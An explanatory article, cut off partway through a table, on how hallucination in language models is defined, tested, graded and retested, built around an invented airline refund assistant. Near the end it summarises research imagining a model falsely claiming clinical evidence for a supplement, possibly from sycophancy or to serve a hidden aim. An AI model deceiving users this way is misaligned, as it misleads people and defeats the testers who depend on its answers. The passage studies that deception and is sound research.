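# Measuring hallucination rates in language models: definitions, risk taxonomies, test design and testing frequency

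## What a hallucination test consists of

A hallucination is an output from a language model that presents false or unsupported information as true. A hallucination test asks a model, or a product that contains one, a set of questions, checks the answers against a source of truth and counts the hallucinations. The main result is the hallucination rate, which is the number of hallucinations divided by a stated total, such as all the answers or all the separate statements in them. Consistent practices for evaluating AI "are only beginning to emerge", according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

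### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To answer a question, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities come from training, which has two stages. In pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. In post-training, they adjust it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate well. Unless developers add a search step, the model doesn't look anything up. Any facts it reproduces are stored in its parameters, the numbers set during training, along with what it has learned about grammar and style.

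A false answer can therefore read as smoothly as a true one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong. Their explanation starts from an easier task: telling valid statements from errors in a pile that holds equal shares of both. Any language model can do this sorting, if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of mistakes in the sorting, provided that its probabilities are well calibrated and that possible errors far outnumber valid statements. Spelling is easy to sort because it follows patterns. Birthdays follow none, and each person has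 364 wrong dates to one right one. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from pretraining should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays, even if the training text contains no errors at all. (A program that always replied "I don't know" would escape the bound, but it would be a hopeless model of language.)

Post-training reduces such errors without removing them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) traces hallucinations to pretraining, post-training and the moment of answering. On post-training, it points out that the automatic scores developers use in place of human approval are imperfect measures of truthfulness, so training can favour answers that merely sound right. Most benchmarks also reward guessing over admitting ignorance. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) note in their survey of the field, *Reliable and Responsible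 Foundation Models*, that each token in an answer depends on the ones before it, so an early error can make everything after it wrong.

An airline's refund rules may have changed since the model's training ended, or may never have appeared in the training text. Developers often address this with retrieval, in which a search program fetches relevant documents or web pages and gives them to the model before it answers. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, compares this to an open-book examination. The search can fetch the wrong document, or the model can misread or ignore the right one. Models do sometimes ignore the retrieved text, and Yang and colleagues describe a bias towards what a model learned in training over the text in its prompt.

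When a model answers from training alone, a tester has to compare the answer with the facts. Retrieval lets the tester also check whether the retrieved documents support the answer. The two checks can give different results. If an assistant accurately repeats an outdated claim from a web page, its answer is supported by the page but false.

### The model and the deployed system

The assistant on an airline's website is a deployed system, meaning a model together with its instructions, retrieved documents, tools and safeguards, as users encounter it. Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, a testing company's account of its work for Singapore Airlines, describes one such assistant. It converted each customer's query into a list of numbers representing the query's meaning. It then searched the airline's own databases, never the open web, using both keywords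 and similarity of meaning, and a language model wrote the reply from the documents it retrieved. The airline also placed instructions before and after each query to keep the replies within set limits.

Changing any of these parts can change the answers even if the model stays the same, so a hallucination rate measured on the model alone is a poor guide to the assistant's rate. For this reason, the AI Verify Foundation (2025), which IMDA set up to develop AI testing, urges testers to shift their focus from the safety of models to the reliability of the whole systems around them.

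Outside testers often cannot see the parts of the system they are testing. AI Verify Foundation's *Public Road Safety Chatbot* (2025) describes how a firm called Verify AI tested an insurer's driving-advice chatbot with access only to its final answers. The insurer kept the model's identity and safeguard details confidential. Verify AI could ask as many questions as it liked, but it had trouble confirming suspected hallucinations and finding their causes because it could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

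### One question through every step

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline's own page on bereavement travel ruled out applications after the trip. In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the technology, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but a test of a present-day assistant should catch this kind of error.

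Suppose customers of an invented airline ask its assistant, "How long do I have to claim a refund?" The airline's policy allows 30 days from the ticket's date of issue and returns the money to the card used for payment. To measure this assistant's hallucination rate, a tester defines the error, lists the risks, chooses the system and the questions, collects answers, grades them, computes a rate, and later repeats the whole process.

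A test starts with a definition of the error, which settles cases that would otherwise be disputed later. If the assistant replies "90 days", the answer is false under any definition. Suppose it adds that the money will arrive within seven working days, which may be true, but the policy contains nothing about timing. This addition is a hallucination only if the definition covers unsupported statements as well as contradicted ones, and researchers differ on whether it should. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) observes that the field has no single working definition, so the tester has to write one down.

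The list of risks sets out what could go wrong and how much it would matter. A customer who thinks the limit is 90 days may miss the real deadline and lose the price of the ticket, while one who thinks it is 14 days only hurries. At Singapore Airlines, the team began with five kinds of failure: inaccurate or incomplete answers, offensive output, biased output, leaks of private data, and vulnerability to users who try to trick the system. It then assessed how severe and how likely each was, given the existing safeguards, and Resaro concentrated its testing on inaccurate or incomplete answers.

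Next the tester settles which version of the system to test and on what date, and chooses the questions. Customers will word the same question differently. Some will write "refund deadline??", some will misspell it, and some will ask about a ticket that somebody else bought. Each question needs a reference, the source of truth against which the grader will check the answer. Here it is the refund policy on the day of the test, and the tester may also draw up a model answer from it ("30 days from the date of issue"). A fixed set of questions with references and a scoring rule is a benchmark, which IMDA likens to an exam paper with its answer key and marking scale. Some benchmarks are public and let anyone compare many models on general knowledge, but none of these will contain this airline's refund policy, so the tester has to build a benchmark for it.

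Resaro used 2,800 questions. About two-thirds came entirely from a language model, and the rest were questions from the airline's internal tests, altered with synonyms and misspellings. Generating questions takes little effort and lets a tester cover far more cases than staff could by hand, but the questions may miss what an expert would think to ask. Norman and colleagues, who built a set of 64 questions on voting rules and medical diagnosis, concluded that the resulting rates lack validity unless experts take part from the start. For the refund question, the expert is probably someone who handles refunds.

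Collecting the answers is mostly mechanical. The tester submits each question and stores the reply with the date and settings, plus the retrieved documents if the airline will share them. Product restrictions can complicate this. The insurer's chatbot accepted no more than 300 characters at a time and stopped answering after ten queries in a row, so Verify AI had to write its own scripts to submit the questions and record the replies. Because replies can vary, a tester must also decide whether to ask each question once or several times.

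Suppose our assistant replies: "You have 90 days from your ticket's date of issue to claim a refund. We return the money to the card you paid with, and it arrives within seven working days." The grader is the person, program or model that decides whether this is false. The grader can judge the reply as a whole or check it claim by claim, where a claim is a single statement. This reply splits into four claims. Yang and colleagues describe the usual sequence as splitting the output, verifying each piece and combining the verdicts into a score.

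| Claim in the reply | The airline's policy | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has 90 days to claim | 30 days | Contradicted |
| The period starts on the ticket's date of issue | Date of issue | Supported |
| The money goes back to the card that paid | The card that paid | Supported |
| The money arrives within seven working days | No mention | Unsupported |

A person could grade four claims in a minute, but grading thousands of replies would take far longer, so testers commonly use a second language model to split the replies into claims and check them. Yang and colleagues warn that this grader can hallucinate too, and IMDA advises testers to have human experts check a sample of its verdicts.

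The hallucination rate depends on what the tester counts. If only contradicted claims count, the rate for this reply is 1 in 4, or 25%. If unsupported claims count as well, it is 2 in 4, or 50%. If the tester grades whole replies, it is 1 in 1, or 100%. A full test will also include abstentions, replies in which the assistant declines to answer or admits that it does not know. If 200 questions produce 20 false answers and 20 abstentions, the rate is 10% of all questions, or about 11% of the questions that the assistant tried to answer. Abstentions can badly distort a score if testers don't count them separately. In the road-safety test, many of the "errors" in the accuracy scores were refusals, in which the chatbot gave no incorrect advice.

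None of these figures measures what a reply leaves out. If an assistant gives the 30-day limit but not the date it starts from, it has made no false claim, but the customer may still miss the deadline. Resaro therefore scored completeness separately, by checking how many of the claims in the reference answer appeared in the reply.

The last step is to repeat the test. If the airline extends its limit to 60 days, testers using the old reference would mark correct answers as false until somebody updates it. The airline may also replace the model, reword the instructions or add documents to the search. IMDA recommends retesting after significant changes like these, in response to users' feedback and at scheduled reviews, more often where information dates quickly. Resaro advises continued testing even when the system stays the same, because customers may start asking different questions. AIUC-1,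 a certification standard for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for their users), requires outside experts to test for hallucinations at least every three months, according to myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an online copy of the requirement.

### Who runs the tests and who uses the results

Developers test their own systems first. Singapore Airlines had put its assistant through several rounds of questions from its own business units, and fixed the problems they found, before Resaro tested it. Academics build many of the public benchmarks and study whether the scores are valid. Independent evaluators such as Resaro and Verify AI test other companies' products, usually with those companies' cooperation and whatever access they allow. Auditors examine the organisation around the system. BSI, a British standards and certification body, examines the policies and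 operational controls of companies seeking an AIUC-1 certificate.

The most direct use of a hallucination rate is to decide whether to release a product. This requires a pass mark, which IMDA wants organisations to set before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust it to fit them. IMDA does not offer a universal figure, because a hallucination can do far more harm in a medical chatbot than in a poetry app. People who took no part in the test also read the results. NIST (2026) counts business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports, along with researchers and technical staff. A buyer who compares two assistants may see only a percentage for each, without any explanation of how the testers arrived at it.

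But every step involves a choice that can change that percentage. The same refund reply scored 25%, 50% or 100% depending on the definition of hallucination and the unit of counting. Different questions, a stricter grader or last month's version of the assistant could also have changed the score.

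## What counts as a hallucination

Before today's chatbots existed, researchers already disagreed about unsupported additions like the "seven working days" in the refund reply. They first applied the word "hallucination" to programs that translated or summarised a text, where that text was the reference. They kept using the word when models began to answer questions without a source text, and later when models began to operate websites. By then the reference could be a document, the world, the model's training data or the contents of a screen, and researchers often did not specify which.

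### From bad translations to missing buttons

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" for a useful technique, in which a program added plausible detail to a blurry portrait. In translation research, the word came to describe a fault. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, placed it at the extreme end of the errors that translation programs make, and studied two common forms. Detached output is unrelated to the original sentence, while oscillatory output repeats itself. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (2022), which introduced 3,415 annotations of translation errors, also separates "strongly" from "fully" detached translations. Anyone who reads both languages can spot such errors without knowing the subject.

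Summaries are harder, because a summary can depart from an article and still be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) studied one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. Each article had five summaries, four written by programs and one by a journalist. Three annotators marked all the text in each summary that the article did not support. All of this text counted as hallucination, and the annotators sorted it into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the article. For example, one program wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", when the article had described Khan only as a likely rival in the coming election. An extrinsic hallucination adds material that is not in the article, as when another program gave the politician Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel.

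Maynez and colleagues found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of these hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that was not in the article. One program correctly added that the election was in 2016, although the article never gave the year. Maynez and colleagues call this a factual hallucination and argue that summarisers should be free to add such information, as a good sports reporter adds background about the game, though they acknowledge that the field had no consensus on this. Over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong, which is a reason for caution. Pretrained programs had the largest share of correct additions, so that share may well have risen since 2020.

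*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines hallucination as content that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", a definition that later work often quotes. In this usage, a hallucination is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. In the refund reply, "90 days" is intrinsic and "seven working days" is extrinsic.

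This definition doesn't work well for chatbots, which often have no provided source. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The model has not misread a document, and a grader can check the answer only against real-world facts. Many researchers extend "source" to cover general knowledge. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how authors use the term, lists definitions from 2023 alone that describe hallucinations as answers that contradict the truth, content that is untrue "in relation to certain sources", and output that deviates from the training data. An answer could meet any one of these definitions without meeting the others.

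With agents, the term expanded further to include actions. In another example from Liu and colleagues, a user tells an agent to click "Submit" on a payment form. The form has two buttons, "Confirm Payment" and "Cancel", but the agent tries to click a "Submit" button that does not exist. The action implies the false claim that the page has such a button, though the agent never states it.

### Separating hallucination from factuality

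In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) objected to the drift towards judging hallucination against world facts. They kept the terms intrinsic and extrinsic but changed what the output is compared with. Intrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the input context, the text the model received with the question. Extrinsic hallucination is output inconsistent with the model's training data. They treat whether an answer is true of the world as a separate property, called factuality.

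Bang and colleagues use the Olympics to illustrate the difference between a hallucination and a failure of factuality. A model whose training ended in September 2023 tells a user that the latest Summer Games took place in Tokyo. This has been false since the 2024 Paris Games, but it matches the training data, so they call it a failure of factuality and not a hallucination. If the model had named Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, the answer would be an extrinsic hallucination. In another example, a user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they were held according to the document. The answer "Paris" would be an intrinsic hallucination, even though it is true, because it contradicts the document.

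One reason to separate hallucination from factuality is that they have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when its confidence is low will hallucinate less, but declining doesn't add to its knowledge. Retrieval can improve factuality by supplying newer facts. A developer who sees only a combined error rate can't tell which problem to work on. Bang and colleagues also point out that checking factuality requires an outside authority, which can be hard to find or controversial, while hallucination is checked against training data and input, which belong to the system under test.

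Training data is the harder reference to use in practice, because few outsiders can inspect what a commercial model was trained on. Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. Their definition also doesn't count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. By this definition, a model that repeats a quack cure from a web page in its training data has not hallucinated, which users may not expect.

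The new labels also don't match the old ones. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) adopts the scheme and counts a response as an intrinsic hallucination if the supplied text doesn't support it, even if it is true. So the seven-day claim, extrinsic in the older usage, becomes intrinsic. A buyer comparing two reports of "extrinsic hallucination" needs to know which usage each one follows.

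### Naming the reference

Liu and colleagues propose to keep one definition and make everybody fill in the reference. Their framework has these parts:

- *W*, the reference world, is whatever the tester treats as settling the truth. Formally it consists of possible states of the world, possible histories of the interaction, and rules about which combinations are allowed. It can be a document, a database, a chessboard or a web page.
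- *V*, the view function, picks out the part of *W* that the model can see when it answers.
- *P*, the conflict policy, determines which source wins when sources disagree.
- *T*, the truth function, takes a claim and returns true, false or unknown, given *W* and *P*.

Let *x* be the input, *y* the model's output and *C(y)* the set of claims in that output. Then:

*y* hallucinates under *W* and *P* if and only if some claim *c* in *C(y)* has *T(x, c)* = false.

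One false claim is enough to make a reply a hallucination. In the paper's opening example, a model is given the passage "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street in London" and asked where Holmes lives. It replies that Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address. Suppose *W* is the passage, and nothing can override it under *P*. The passage doesn't address whether Holmes is fictional, so that claim is unknown, but it contradicts the claim that he has no real address. That claim is therefore false, and the reply is a hallucination. If *W* is the real world, both claims are true and the same reply is not a hallucination. A researcher in summarisation would probably choose the first reading, and one who works on general questions the second.

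The refund question produces the same reversal. Suppose the airline extended its limit from 14 days to 30 last month, but nobody removed the old policy from the documents the assistant searches, and the assistant retrieves the old page.

| The assistant's answer | *W* is the supplied document (14 days) | *W* is the current policy (30 days) |
|---|---|---|
| "You have 14 days" | True | False, so a hallucination |
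| "You have 30 days" | False, so a hallucination | True |

Both columns are valid. A team can use the first to check whether the model sticks to its documents, but a customer who bought a ticket three weeks ago needs the second. If an airline reported only the first, it would publish a good score for an assistant that turns away valid claims.

*V* doesn't affect whether an answer counts as a hallucination, but it helps locate the cause. In the Nobel example, the model has no access to any of *W*, and its answer is still a hallucination. If the assistant answers "14 days" and the search returned only the old page, the model used the page correctly and the document store needs cleaning. If the search returned only the current page, the model is at fault. If it returned both, the verdict depends on *P*, which might include a rule that the most recent policy overrides earlier ones.

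The simplest *W* is a list of correct answers. A fixed list doesn't work when the truth depends on what has already happened. For example, an agent might need to pick up a lamp before it can see an object. Similarly, whether a customer can still claim a refund depends on the date.

If the refund policy is *W*, the seven-day claim is unknown, so it is not a hallucination under Liu and colleagues' rule as written. Maynez and colleagues would count it as one. Liu and colleagues present earlier definitions as special cases of theirs, but Maynez and colleagues' definition fits only if the tester also declares the document complete, so that anything absent from it counts as false. Liu and colleagues include such a rule in their summarisation example, where they describe the article as a "complete and authoritative description of the events". A tester has to decide whether a refund policy can be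 described the same way. It probably can for deadlines, but probably not for how long a bank takes to process a payment.

### Confident errors

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, where "confident" means only that the response does not openly express uncertainty. They focus more on how the model words its error than on the reference. If 90 days is wrong, "The limit is 90 days" is a hallucination, while "I'm not sure, but it may be 90 days" is not, because the customer can tell that it needs checking.

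Kim and colleagues collected 91 papers on text models with "hallucination" in the title, published at five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. In a small survey of 24 researchers who were first authors on such papers, 23 thought that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so.

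The second half of the proposal divides confident errors by whether the model can answer correctly when the question is worded differently. If it can, the error is a semantic illusion. The term comes from psychology. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. A confabulation persists however the question is worded, probably because the model never learned the fact or cannot retrieve it.

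The tester gives each question one label based on all the responses to it. The tester asks the original question, then repeats it with different wordings, instructions and randomness settings, never adding a hint. If the original answer is correct, there is no error to label. If it isn't correct but any variant gets a correct answer, the question is labelled a semantic illusion. If no version gets a correct answer and at least one response expresses uncertainty, the label is expressed uncertainty, which does not count as hallucination. If every response is wrong and none expresses uncertainty, the label is confabulation.

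Kim and colleagues tried this with 30 paraphrases of each question and found that about ten gave labels that agreed well with those from the full set (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance, was about 0.8). The labels also varied less than the answers. One model gave identical text under different settings only 34% of the time, but its labels matched 85% of the time. Testing more paraphrases can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion but not the reverse, because one correct answer is enough for the second label. The share of confabulations is therefore an upper limit on how often the model cannot give the correct answer under any phrasing.

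A lucky guess also counts as a correct answer. If a model didn't know the answer but had a 5% chance of guessing it on each attempt, at least one of ten independent attempts would be correct about 40% of the time. Kim and colleagues confirmed that their paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints but not lucky guesses. Luck matters less for the names and dates they used than it would for yes-or-no questions.

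A model may answer the original question with a confident falsehood and reply "I don't know" to one of the variants. If no variant gets the right answer, the question is classed as expressed uncertainty rather than a hallucination, even if the user saw the falsehood. Conversely, if a model says "I don't know" at first but gets a paraphrase right, the result is classed as a semantic illusion, which counts as a hallucination. The effect on the totals can be large. When all the instructions asked only for an answer, 36% of the errors were confabulations and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that permitted "I don't know" changed these to 4% and 32%. The labels are useful for diagnosing a model, but a tester who wants to know how often customers receive confident falsehoods should count those directly.

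Whether an error is a semantic illusion or a confabulation predicts which corrections work. Kim and colleagues ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations on two models. With the methods that rely on signs of uncertainty, attempted corrections fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the confabulations. Supplying outside knowledge raised the figure for confabulations to about 20%, which is still lower than one would expect if the missing fact were the only problem. In the audit, 15% of the papers concluded that models needed outside knowledge, but most of those had never tested whether rephrasing, a simpler remedy, would remove the error.

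The detectors also tended to give their highest scores to responses that already expressed uncertainty, rather than to confabulations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average hallucination score was 0.61 for expressed uncertainty, 0.54 for confabulations and 0.43 for semantic illusions. These gaps are smaller than the differences between detectors, and the evidence here is weaker than the evidence on corrections. When the model was allowed to say "I don't know", the detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations. Signals from inside the model, such as its activations, were better than the wording of its answers for detecting confabulations.

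Both models were small (8 and 12 billion parameters), and the questions were trivia with short answers and no documents. An assistant with retrieval is different because its search may return the wrong policy page. Ten paraphrases of a question may then all produce "14 days", and the label "confabulation" would suggest a gap in the model's knowledge when the search caused the error.

### The dispute over the word

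Clinicians use "confabulation" for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell to fill gaps in memory, without meaning to deceive. Several researchers prefer the term to "hallucination", which in psychiatry means perceiving something that isn't there. NIST uses it for all confidently stated false content. Kim and colleagues reserve it for errors that survive rephrasing, arguing that the clinical term implies missing memory. A "confabulation rate" from a company that follows NIST would therefore include the semantic illusions that Kim and colleagues leave out.

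Others prefer "fabrication", including about 40% of the researchers surveyed in a 2024 audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. The audit, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises, covered 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners. "Fabrication" suits an invented court case but fits an outdated refund limit poorly, because the limit wasn't made up. In a 2024 article, Hicks, Humphries and Slater go further and call the output "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without regard for truth. They argue that a model doesn't misperceive anything, and that a single process, indifferent to truth, produces both its true and its false statements.

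These objections have merit as descriptions of what a model does, and they matter to a public that may take the metaphor literally. They matter less to measurement, because a grader who marks "90 days" as false will do so whatever the error is called. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* responds to the objections by settling on one term and separating the phenomenon from the quantity the scale measures. Liu and colleagues consider the word "hallucination" too entrenched to replace.

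### Hard cases

The definitions agree about "90 days" but differ on less obvious errors. The table applies four of them to refund questions. For Kim and colleagues, it uses their basic definition, a confident error, and omits the labels based on rephrasing.

| Case | Maynez and colleagues | Bang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A true claim that the supplied policy doesn't mention | Yes | Yes, intrinsic | Only if the tester declares the policy complete | No |
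| Last year's limit, given from training with no document | Does not apply | No, if the training data gave that limit | Yes, if *W* is the current policy | Yes |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe 90 days", with the policy supplied | Yes | Yes, intrinsic | Usually outside the definition | No |
| The right limit, but a deadline worked out wrongly | Yes | Yes, intrinsic | Yes | Yes |
| A short story about a refund | Does not apply | Unclear | Only if it contradicts the world of the story | Does not apply |
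| A deliberate falsehood | Yes | Yes | Yes by the rule, no by its stated purpose | Yes |

True but unsupported claims and outdated facts are common enough to change a published hallucination rate. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) re-examined 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected after comparing them with heart-disease guidelines. Only 284 contradicted the guidelines. Another 50 were correct according to some other source, 37 reflected different versions of the guidance, and the checker had wrongly rejected the remaining 235, which agreed with the guidelines. A tester would count the 50 as hallucinations if the definition covers any claim outside the reference, but not if it covers only false claims. Even a correct claim can be a problem for a doctor who can't trace it to the guidelines.

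Whether hedged errors count as hallucinations affects comparisons between models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with impossible programming requests, such as ones that relied on things that don't exist. Some models pointed out a problem but wrote the code anyway, which the benchmark counts as a hedged hallucination. Hedged cases made up 29% of hallucinations in the three models with the lowest hallucination rates, compared with 4% in the two oldest models. Excluding hedged cases, as Kim and colleagues do, would therefore widen the gap between these two groups. Across all 17 models, the tendency for better models to have a larger share of hedged cases was moderate and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

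Liu and colleagues treat hedges differently, leaving vague ones outside their definition and insisting that a grader must not turn "X is likely true" into "X is true". They include claims such as "X is 70% likely" because someone can test them. Both approaches leave a loophole. If only confident errors count as hallucinations, an assistant that opened every reply with "I may be wrong, but" would never hallucinate, and customers would soon stop noticing the warning.

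In an example of the reasoning slip, the assistant correctly gives the limit for a ticket issued on 10 March as 30 days, but puts the deadline at 12 April instead of 9 April. All four definitions count this as a hallucination because the policy and the date together rule out the answer, although some people would call it bad arithmetic instead. An agent might also have the correct deadline but file the claim on 10 April because it did other tasks first. The customer loses the refund in both cases, but Liu and colleagues call the second a planning error because the agent has the facts right and takes the wrong action.

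A definition of hallucination has to allow for invention in fiction. Maynez and colleagues observe that open-ended writing "requires the model to hallucinate text", and they confine their definition to tasks with a source. The definition by Liu and colleagues works better for fiction, because a tester can make the story itself the reference, *W*. A model then hallucinates if it calls the heroine an only child in the third chapter after giving her a sister in the first. The training-data definition gives no clear answer, because a new story isn't supposed to be in the training data.

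A model's output is least helpful for identifying deliberate deception. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a model falsely telling a user that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it. The model may have lacked the facts and produced a plausible sentence. It may have learned in training that agreeing with users earns approval. Or it may be pursuing an aim that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. The sentence is the same in all three cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that the cases differ in what best explains the output, and that finding the explanation takes other evidence, such as whether the falsehoods increase when the model stands to gain from them.

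Liu and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for errors in the model's picture of the world and to exclude cases where training has rewarded it for sounding sure. But their formal rule depends only on the claims in the output, so lies meet it as easily as honest mistakes do. A tester who sees only the replies cannot tell which cases to exclude, so an ordinary hallucination test will count lies along with mistakes, and its results shouldn't be read as evidence about motive. It will also miss deception that uses only true statements. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues reviewed tested for made-up content, but only three touched on claims that are accurate but misleading.

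### One definition or several

Liu and colleagues argue for a shared definition because a claim that a technique "reduces hallucinations by 40%" doesn't specify what has decreased. A model can become more faithful to documents and less accurate about the world at the same time, and these results seem contradictory if "hallucination" is left undefined. Stating *W* for each test makes clear that the two results measure different things. The framework also helps explain why retrieval is so useful for factual questions, where the truth is in documents, and of so little use when a model has to keep track of a running program. Where a tester can specify all of *W*, as in chess, a computer can generate questions and grade the answers without human annotators. Liu and colleagues have since built a benchmark, HalluWorld, on this idea.

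The opposing view is that researchers in each field already have methods that suit it, and have improved them without waiting for agreement. Someone who tests summaries needs a way to compare two texts, and someone who tests a web agent needs a record of the page. One experiment offers some support for keeping the methods separate. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on four tasks, one intrinsic and three extrinsic in the newer usage. The estimates were often only weakly related to hallucination. The strength of the relationship varied widely between tasks, and an estimator that ranked high on one task could rank low on another. The three models were small and old by current standards, but the results suggest that hallucination may not be a single phenomenon.

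Another objection is that this approach measures the wrong thing. According to Kalai and colleagues, models hallucinate because tests reward guessing, so tests should measure whether a model admits that it doesn't know. Liu and colleagues agree that this would reduce hallucinations, but reply with the example of an agent that has failed to notice a button on a page. Even if the agent honestly reports that it is unsure how to go on, it still hasn't submitted the form.

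The shared definition leaves several choices to the tester, including *W*. Two testers can both follow it, choose a different *W* and reach opposite verdicts on the same reply, as with the 14-day answer, so agreeing on the definition would not make their rates comparable. It would, however, let readers see that the rates aren't comparable, which most published rates don't currently allow. Liu and colleagues concede that no complete *W* exists for open questions about the world, and that testers must use a dated and limited one, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia. They also leave testers to decide how to divide an answer into claims and which source to follow when sources conflict.

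Most of these choices are manageable for a single product. The airline could define a hallucination as any claim about refunds that contradicts the policy in force on the day of the test, regardless of which documents the assistant retrieved. It could separately count claims that the policy neither confirms nor rules out, and false claims that come with a warning. A buyer who prefers a stricter definition could add those to the hallucination count if the report gives all three counts and not just a percentage.

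## From a list of risks to a test plan

The airline has defined hallucination, but its testers still have to choose which questions to ask. An assistant can be wrong about deadlines, fees, phone numbers or web pages, and no team has time to test them all equally. A risk taxonomy is an organised list of the ways a system can fail or do harm, usually with severity levels. Testers use it to decide which questions to write, how many of each kind, and how many false answers to accept.

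The AI Standards Hub says that the EU's AI Act and an international guide on product safety both define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A hallucination test estimates how often the assistant gives a false answer, which is only part of that probability. Estimates of how many customers act on false answers, and how much they lose, have to come from complaints, court rulings or the judgement of people who handle refunds.

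### Four ways to sort the same errors

Hallucinations can be sorted by their relation to the source, which separates claims that contradict the refund policy from claims that the policy doesn't support. A tester can write questions for each kind. The policy answers "How long do I have to claim a refund?", so that question can expose a contradiction. "When will the money arrive?" tests whether the assistant will invent an answer that the policy doesn't give. A test made only of answerable questions could easily miss the invented "seven working days". But this sorting doesn't help the tester choose subjects to ask about or rank the errors by severity, since an unsupported promise can cost more than a figure that contradicts the policy.

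Sorting by content (policies, figures, names, citations) produces the most questions, because each type has its own reference. A grader can check a fee against the fee table, a phone number against the staff directory and a link by opening it. The tester can go through the policy and write a question for every number in it. AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) describes how testers of the road-safety chatbot automated this step by having a language model generate questions from the chatbot's knowledge base. Questions made this way cover only what the documents contain, so the tester has to add unanswerable questions separately.

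Causes are harder to use. In July 2026 the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the firm behind the AIUC-1 standard, advised the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* suggests sorting AI incidents by source of failure, such as model, data, configuration, tool or third party. A reply rarely reveals which source was at fault, so a tester who sees only replies can't count errors by source. Testers can still use these categories to design experiments. For example, a tester with access to the airline's document store could leave last year's policy in it and see whether the assistant repeats the old limit.

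Sorting risks by consequence sets priorities. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates reported incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The Australian Government's *Risk consequence guidance table* also has five levels and describes what each would look like for a given risk, which helps two people choose the same level. A consequence such as "customer loses money" isn't a test question, so the tester has to work backwards from it to what the model might get wrong. A customer who is told too late a date may miss the deadline for a refund and lose the money, so the test needs questions about deadlines. MIT acknowledges that ratings of single incidents don't capture diffuse harms that build up across many events. For example, if a model quotes the wrong fee to 5,000 customers, each incident could be rated negligible.

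A workable plan therefore needs to generate questions from content types and use the consequences of errors to decide how many to ask. Classifying errors by their relation to the source helps vary the questions within each type, and classifying them by cause becomes useful once the assistant has failed.

### What AIUC-1 requires

The AIUC-1 release of 15 July 2026 deals with hallucination mainly through five requirements.

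| Requirement | What the company must do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| C001, risk taxonomy | List risks with severity levels and examples that suit its industry and product | Which risks to list and how to grade them |
| C002, testing before deployment | Test internally across the risk categories, assess the problems found and record who approved the release | The result needed for approval |
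| D001, safeguards | Introduce measures such as fact-checking, citations and flags on uncertain answers | How well the measures must work |
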